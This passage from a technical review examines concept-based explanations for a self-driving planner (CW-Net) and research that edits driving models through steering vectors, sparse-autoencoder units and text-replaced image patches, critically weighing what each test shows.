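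Although the label was wrong about the road, it could still accurately describe the planner's internal state and help explain its behavior. The planner may have treated the empty road like the training scenes in which a vehicle had stopped ahead. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), Motional's account of the project, describes the planner as "hallucinating" a stopped vehicle on the basis of its training data.

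This makes a false detection more useful to an engineer than it would be in a description of the scene. If the score reflects what made the planner brake, correcting the display to read "no vehicle" would hide the fault. The engineer would instead look for training scenes that resemble this stretch of road and find out what they have in common.

Removing the cone shows that the car stops without it, but not that the stopped-vehicle concept caused the stop, because everything else at the location stayed the same. Some feature of the map could have caused both the concept's high score and the braking. Testing the concept itself would require changing its score while leaving the scene unchanged.

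### A safe stop that hid a fault

The researchers also tested how the car reacted to a cyclist who was crossing, swaying or stationary. The driver approached the cyclist and switched on self-driving at a speed that felt safe. The car stopped every time, so the planner seemed to be working.

Throughout these tests, the score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver gradually noticed this and became more careful, switching on self-driving at lower speeds in later tests.

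A later analysis showed that the caution was justified. The perception software had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable inputs for cyclists and did not account for this one. It chose trajectories that would have led to a collision, and the car stopped only because its built-in rule-based safety systems overruled the planner.

The display was useful here, but the low score alone could not identify the fault. The held-out tests had already shown that the classifier could not recognise cyclists. A planner that handled cyclists perfectly could have produced the same low score if its concept classifier was poor. Kenny and colleagues suggest other possible reasons for the score, such as too few training scenes with cyclists or an ineffective training method. Only the later analysis of the planner's inputs and trajectories could show which explanation was right.

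Before the road tests, the researchers could also have noticed the 0% precision for "close to cyclist", which is a good reason to check whether a planner receives any information about cyclists. Comparing the concept's score with and without a cyclist on the track would then show whether the display responds to cyclists at all.

### Does the display show what caused the decision?

Kenny and colleagues call CW-Net's explanations "causally faithful" because the planner's final decisions depend only on the concept scores. In the main version, the reward layer takes only these scores as input, so the planner cannot change its decision unless at least one score changes.

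This guarantee covers the whole set of scores, but not whichever concept has the highest percentage on the dashboard. Suppose the planner is choosing between two trajectories, and the reward is 2 × "approaching stopped vehicle" + 1 × "close to another vehicle":

| Candidate | Approaching stopped vehicle | Close to another vehicle | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| Drive on | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 |

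The planner brakes, and the dashboard shows 90% for the stopped vehicle and 30% for the nearby one. The choice depends entirely on the nearby-vehicle concept, though a driver would naturally blame the stopped vehicle. The stopped-vehicle concept adds 1.8 to the rewards of both candidates, so it doesn't affect the choice. If an engineer set it to zero for both, the planner would still brake, because braking would have a reward of 0.3 and the other candidate 0.1.

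A dashboard that showed the scores for the chosen trajectory and the best alternative would avoid this mistake. If the reward layer is a simple weighted sum, the dashboard could also multiply each concept's score difference by its weight. The driver would then see which concepts most affected the choice.

The guarantee does not cover the concept names either. The training labels describe the type of scene, which is the same for every candidate trajectory. If the scores measured only the named concepts, all the candidates in a scene would get the same scores and the same reward, and the planner would have no basis for choosing between them. Yet it agreed with the original planner in at least 94% of cases. The scores must therefore also carry information about the trajectories, a form of the concept leakage found in the knee X-ray models.

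This matters for the phantom stop because human drivers usually brake in training scenes with a stopped vehicle ahead. The classifier's input encodes both the scene and the candidate trajectory, so braking alone may produce a high "approaching stopped vehicle" score. The dashboard score would then rise whenever the planner selected a braking trajectory, before the car slowed down.

Across the tests, the car tended to slow down when this score rose above 0.5. The researchers present this as evidence that the concept strongly predicts braking. It does, but so would a score that partly measures braking. An engineer could check for this by comparing the scores of braking and non-braking candidates in the same scene. If only the braking candidates scored high, "planning to brake" might be a better name.

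The most direct test would be to replay the phantom stop with the "approaching stopped vehicle" score set to zero for every candidate, and see whether the planner drives on. As a control, the engineer would do the same with other concepts. CW-Net's design makes this edit easy, but Kenny and colleagues report no such test. Their interventions changed the car's position, the cone and the driver's behaviour, but not the model.

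Even that test might be hard to interpret in an unusual scene. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025), a study of concept-based models, argues that the extra information in such models can become misleading on inputs unlike the training data. Correcting a concept may then fail to improve the prediction. If the planner still braked after the edit, the concept might be irrelevant, or the other scores might still contain enough information to make it brake.

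The car does not always do what the planner chooses. The researchers ran the planner through *Lab2Car*, software that converts an experimental planner's rough trajectory into a safe and comfortable one that the car can physically follow. The car's own safety rules can also intervene, as they did in the cyclist test, when the car braked although the planner had not chosen a safe stop. Tomov writes that if the car brakes, "it's because a given concept triggered it", but this explanation applies to the planner's choices, not to every movement of the car.

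### What 120 people learned from the explanations

One safety driver's reactions could reflect temperament, so Kenny and colleagues also ran an online study with 120 people. Participants followed simulated versions of the three situations. One group saw CW-Net's explanations, and a control group saw generic explanations of similar length. Everyone then rated how far they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken explanation, such as that the car had stopped because of the cone.

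The average rating was 3.37 (standard deviation 1.63) with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 (standard deviation 0.89) with generic ones. The gap of 1.58 standard deviations is very large for a study of this kind and extremely unlikely to be due to chance.

The result shows that people will give up a wrong explanation when the display offers a better one. In all three situations, the researchers already knew that the driver's first idea was wrong. Trusting the display was therefore always the right response, so the result does not show that people can tell a good explanation from a bad one.

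With a precision of 23%, the display will often report things that are not there. A stricter study would include cases where the driver was right and the display was misleading. For instance, the dashboard could show "approaching stopped vehicle" when the cone was the true cause. If people abandoned the correct explanation just as readily, the display would be changing their minds without making them better informed.

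Participants also had no car to control. The study did not measure whether they would notice a changing percentage while watching the road, take over in time or avoid a collision. The ratings did not require them to predict the car's next move, which a driver needs to do to intervene.

The choice of situations also makes the display look more useful than it may be on an ordinary drive. Kenny and colleagues say the explanations "proved beneficial" in all three. Their supplementary material mentions a fourth, omitted from the main account, in which the stopped-vehicle concept was not the cause. Nobody can estimate how often a driver should believe the display without a count of every time it helped, misled or made no difference.

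### The published version and later studies

*Nature* published a later version of the work on 2 September 2026. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million examples of driving scenes, which lets it identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings. The held-out scores from 2024 do not support such a strong claim. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, a newsletter account of the published work, also notes errors in concept classification.

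The later work included better tests of whether people could predict the car's behaviour. According to The Rundown, one online study involved nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts, and another analysed responses from 99 people and compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering. This information is a more demanding comparison than a generic explanation because a driver can often predict a stop from seeing the car slow down. The researchers reported that the concepts improved predictions, including during surprising events.

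The 99-person study used recordings made on public roads while a person drove the car, so the concept scores could not have caused the car's movements. The study can show that concepts help people anticipate what happens on the road, but not whether the concepts explain an autonomous car's decisions.

The researchers describe CW-Net on their project page as a proof of concept, tested in a limited number of scenarios with one type of planner. They report that drivers needed time to interpret the percentages, and warn that a display in a commercial car must not distract the driver. Nobody has yet shown that CW-Net reduces crashes.

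Engineers could benefit sooner, because they can study a recording after the drive. Tomov writes that the explanation of the phantom stop helped the researchers "ultimately resolve the car's quirk", but does not say what they changed. Tomov also describes the planner as an earlier experimental version with "notable gaps". Testing the planner at the same location before and after the repair would show whether the concept had led the engineers to the right fault. The published CW-Net tests changed what people knew and did, but other researchers have since edited driving models directly.

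### Verdicts

Editing a concept is marked "not tested" in all three situations because nobody changed a score inside the model. The verdicts below are about how good a guide the display is to the planner's behaviour.

| Situation | What the display suggested | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop near the pick-up zone | The car had stopped because of nearby vehicles. | As predicted | The car started once the driver had moved it away from them, although the move could have changed other things too. |
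| Stop next to the traffic cone | The planner was reacting as if a stopped vehicle were ahead. | Partly | The car stopped again without the cone, but nobody tested whether the stopped-vehicle score caused the braking. |
| Stop for the cyclist | The planner was not responding to the cyclist. | As predicted | A later analysis confirmed it, but the low score could also have come from a poor concept classifier. |

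## Editing driving models through named features

In the CW-Net tests, the researchers moved the car and the traffic cone but never changed a concept score inside the planner. Other teams have edited features inside driving models and measured the effect on the predicted or planned path, mostly on recorded drives. All the systems in this section are research models.

### Vectors for speed and direction

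In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner (2024) edited networks that forecast where cars, cyclists and pedestrians will go over the next few seconds. These networks receive each road user's recent movements, a map and the state of the traffic lights. A self-driving car can use the forecasts to plan its path, but the networks do not control the car.

A program assigns the labels from measurements rather than exemplars. It labels a movement "low speed" below 25 km/h and "high speed" above 50 km/h, and labels a path "left" or "right" if its heading changes by more than 15 degrees in total. The labels are therefore reliable, but a vector fitted to them can still capture something other than the labeled feature.

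To make the speed vector, Taş and Wagner collect the network's activations for slow and fast road users and subtract the slow ones from the fast ones. They then use principal component analysis to reduce the differences to a single direction, v. To edit a forecast, they add this vector to the activations h for each moment of the recorded movement:

h′ = h + τv

The strength τ can be positive or negative. The same method produces vectors that point from decelerating to accelerating, from left to right and from pedestrian to vehicle. In a refined version, the researchers encode the activations with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), find the direction among its units and decode that direction into an ordinary vector.

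On Waymo's recorded drives, the forecast speed rose and fell nearly in proportion to τ, as it should if the speed vector works as its name suggests. For changes of up to 50% in either direction, the correlation between τ and the change in speed was 0.988 with the plain vector and 0.993 with the SAE version. The relationship could still be slightly curved, since even y = x² has a correlation of 0.968 between 0 and 1. With the SAE version, a τ of −50 reduced the forecast speed by roughly 50%.

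The researchers also altered the recordings so that everyone moved at about half speed after the forecast began. The closest of the network's forecasts missed the slowed paths by 3.27 metres on average without the edit and by 1.17 metres with a τ of −50. The error was 1.69 metres at −30 and 1.81 metres at −70, so even a rough setting helped. But the researchers knew how much they had slowed the traffic, and an engineer in a new city would have to estimate the change in speed.

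### Where the vectors failed

On Argoverse 2, another collection of recorded drives, the speed vector could not reduce the forecast speed by more than 3%. Taş and Wagner suggest that a precise vector needs activations that clearly separate slow from fast movement. A linear classifier identified the speed class from the activations with 94.5% accuracy on Waymo but only 75.3% on Argoverse 2. This fits their explanation, but the datasets also differ in other ways, such as how many road users are stationary.

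The choice of examples mattered too. On Waymo, a vector fitted to low and high speeds had a correlation of 0.993, but one fitted to moderate and high speeds had a correlation of only 0.355, though an engineer could reasonably call either one "speed".

In one example, applying a strong rightward vector to a left-turning car made the car stationary instead of turning it right. The researchers suspect that the vector cancelled the left turn in the car's recorded past, so that the car appeared to have been standing still.

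The vectors also overlap much more than their names suggest. The plain speed vector is only 10.9 degrees from the pedestrian-to-vehicle vector and 11.5 degrees from the acceleration vector. Taş and Wagner expected this, because vehicles usually move faster than pedestrians. At 10.9 degrees, a step along one vector moves 98% as far along the other, so the pedestrian-to-vehicle vector would probably change the forecast speed almost as well. They measured the proportional response only for the speed vector, so their results do not show that "speed" describes that vector better than the other two names would.

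### Named concepts in a camera-based model

In *Driving through the Concept Gridlock* (2023), Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues built a concept bottleneck model that predicts the steering angle and the distance to the vehicle ahead. It uses CLIP to score each video frame against 643 scene descriptions, such as "clear skies", and a second network combines the scores over time. They trained and tested the model on recorded drives.

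The concepts were displayed as explanations but not edited. The explanations were often partly wrong. Crowd workers who checked the three main concepts for short videos judged all three correct in 23% of reviews on one dataset and 19% on the other.

An edit would also be hard to interpret because the second network receives the car's past speed, steering angle and distance to the vehicle ahead, as well as the concept scores. If the score for a nearby car were set to zero, the model could still respond to the measured distance. Koh and colleagues warned about this kind of bypass in their work on knee X-rays.

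### Replacing parts of the scene with words

In *Drive Anywhere*, Wang, Maalouf and colleagues (2023) built a system that lets engineers edit a scene using words. It uses an image-and-text model like CLIP to convert each patch of the camera image into a vector. A program finds the word that best matches a patch and can then replace the patch's vector with the vector for another word. For example, an engineer could replace "car" with "deer" without a picture of a deer on the road.

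The researchers tested whether the model could still drive after they replaced image patches with text of similar meaning. They used closed-loop simulation, in which the model's decisions move the car and determine what the camera shows next. The score is the share of a roughly 20-second run that the car completes without leaving its lane, hitting something or pointing too far in the wrong direction.

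The score was 1.000 with no replacements, 0.984 when the program replaced only patches that closely matched a word, and 0.657 when it replaced patches regardless of how well they matched. A word such as "road" may describe a patch correctly but omit details the car needs, such as exactly where the road's edge is.

This result suggests a control for debugging a driving model this way. If replacing "car" with "deer" makes the model drive badly, the cause could be the deer or the switch from image to text. Replacing the image of the car with the word "car" would show how much of the change comes from the switch. Wang and colleagues also drove their model on a real Lexus, but the replacement scores come from simulation.

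More recent models combine images and language throughout. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) describes edits along concept directions that changed a model's description of a scene, for instance by placing a pedestrian on the right instead of the left. Such edits may not change the path the car takes. In robotics, *SteerAct* (2026) reports that editing directions for speed and motion in vision-language-action models changed how robots moved. A brief search of preprints found no study that edited a driving model of this type, or a pedestrian detector, by concept and measured the resulting motion, but the search was too limited to show that none exists.

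### Units that respond to stop signs

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) edited a planner that uses a single front camera. The planner proposes 50 trajectories and chooses the one with the lowest predicted error. The researchers trained an SAE with 384 units on the planner's activations from just before it proposes the trajectories.

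To find units that respond to things that should make a car stop, researchers used an image editor to turn green lights red or add stop signs or pedestrians. They recorded which units' activations changed, then amplified each one separately and measured the planned braking. If adding a stop sign makes a unit more active, amplifying that unit should make the planner brake harder.

The direction of the effect matched this prediction in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing. The correlation between a unit's response to the picture and its effect on braking was 0.172, so the response explains only about 3% of the variation in the effect. Some of the mismatch may come from the image editor, which in one case also deleted parked cars when it added a stop sign.

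The researchers also compared each unit's effect on braking and path curvature with its usual association on unedited images. The directions agreed for 56.7% of units for braking but only 40.3% for curvature, so an engineer who amplified a unit because it was active on sharp bends would get the wrong result more often than not.

Amplifying unit 137 increased planned braking in all 64 scenes tested, which made it the most reliable unit for braking. But the researchers labelled its group of units "high-speed straight driving", based on the scenes where the group was most active. An engineer reading that label would expect amplifying the unit to make the car go faster. The label may still be right, because a planner should brake when the car is going very fast.

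### Switching off three units

Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, edited GTRS, a planner that gives each candidate trajectory separate scores for collisions, staying on the road, obeying traffic lights and making progress. They set three SAE units to zero: one that lowered several of the planner's scores and two closely related to it. They chose the units by their effects, not their names, as in the 2026 study of X-ray report generators.

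| Measure on the NAVSIM benchmark | With the SAE, no edit | Three units at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The edited planner was safer but made less progress. An engineer would start with the original planner, which has no SAE and scored 0.524 overall. The edited planner improves on that score by 0.069, not 0.096.

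Motzkus and Bernhard do not report the effect of switching off three random units. This control matters because small disturbances can improve this planner by chance. A different SAE, for example, raised the overall score to 0.552 without any edit.

They did name some other units from the images that activated them. The "car ahead" units affected every score, including the one for traffic lights, probably because cars often stop behind each other at lights. Suppressing these units could therefore change how the planner behaves at a red light.

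### Moving another car inside the model

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) edited where three driving models predicted another vehicle would go. They divided the area around the car into 64 squares, each 12.5 metres wide, and fitted a direction for each square. Adding a square's direction to the model's activations for the other vehicle moves that vehicle's predicted position into the square. If the new position blocks the car's path, the model should plan to slow down or go around.

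The plan changed in 113 of 181 cases across the three models. One model changed its route in 20 of 23 cases but sped up in only 4 of the 15 cases where it should have. In 34 of the 181 cases, the researchers corrected a wrong expectation instead of creating a conflict, and the plan improved in 20 of those 34.

The researchers read the plan from the activations with a linear classifier and did not let the edited model drive. The classifier can only identify a square, so it would miss a swerve of a metre or two, which can be enough to avoid a cyclist.

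### From a planned path to a driven one

On the road, the model's plan moves the car, which changes the next camera image and therefore the next plan. Recorded data lacks this feedback because each image comes from the original drive, whatever the model plans.

Suppose the car ahead drives at a steady 10 m/s, and a planner chooses a speed in m/s equal to half the distance to that car in metres. An edit then cuts every planned speed by 20%.

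| | Before the edit | Edited, on recorded data | Edited, after driving for a while |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the car ahead | 20 m | 20 m | 25 m |
| Planned speed | 10 m/s | 8 m/s | 10 m/s |

The recorded test correctly shows a 20% drop in planned speed. When the car drives, however, it falls back until the gap is 25 metres, then returns to its old speed and keeps the longer gap, because 0.8 × 0.5 × 25 = 10.

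Feedback can also make an edit's effect grow. If an edit shifts the car 10 centimetres to the right every half-second and nothing corrects it, the car will be 2 metres off course after ten seconds. The camera may then show views unlike any in the training data.

In the planner that Gagvani and colleagues studied, the car's recent motion alone accounted for 24.0% of the variation in the SAE units, compared with 14.3% for the image alone. An edit that slows the car would therefore soon change the activations it was meant to control. They tested only on recorded data, so they could not measure this effect.

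Editing a forecast also does not change the traffic it predicts. If an engineer edits a forecast to show an oncoming car slowing down, the real car keeps its speed, and a planner that relies on the forecast could pull out in front of it.

Other modules can also override the planner, as CW-Net's backup system did when it stopped the car for the cyclist. In a road test, such a system could make a harmful edit look safe or prevent a useful one from having an effect.

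Closed-loop tests capture how a model's actions affect what it sees next, but a model can score well on them and still have a fault. When Jeon and colleagues removed all other vehicles from simulated scenes, two of their models left the road more often, although the task should have become easier. A convincing test of a feature edit would start the edited and unedited models from the same position, let both drive, and repeat the run with an equally large edit to an unrelated feature.

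### Verdicts

None of the results below comes from editing a feature in a real car. Of these edits, only the text replacements in *Drive Anywhere* were tested in continuous simulated driving. Motzkus and Bernhard describe their improvement on NAVSIM as closed-loop, but they also call NAVSIM an open-loop benchmark.

| Edit | Tested on | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed vector, Waymo | Recorded drives | As predicted | Forecast speed changed almost in proportion to the edit, although vectors with other names might do the same. |
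| Speed vector, Argoverse 2 | Recorded drives | Partly | The vector could not slow forecasts by more than 3%. |
| Concepts for steering angle and distance | Recorded drives | Not tested | The researchers only displayed the concepts. |
| Image patches replaced with matching text | Closed-loop simulation | Partly | Driving was almost unaffected by close matches but got much worse with poor ones. |
| Units that respond to red lights, stop signs and pedestrians | Recorded drives | Partly | Braking changed in the expected direction in 61% of cases. |
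| Three GTRS units switched off | NAVSIM benchmark | Partly | Most scores rose, but progress fell and there was no random control. |
| Another vehicle's expected position | Recorded scenes | Partly | The plan changed in 113 of 181 cases, but the edited models did not drive. |
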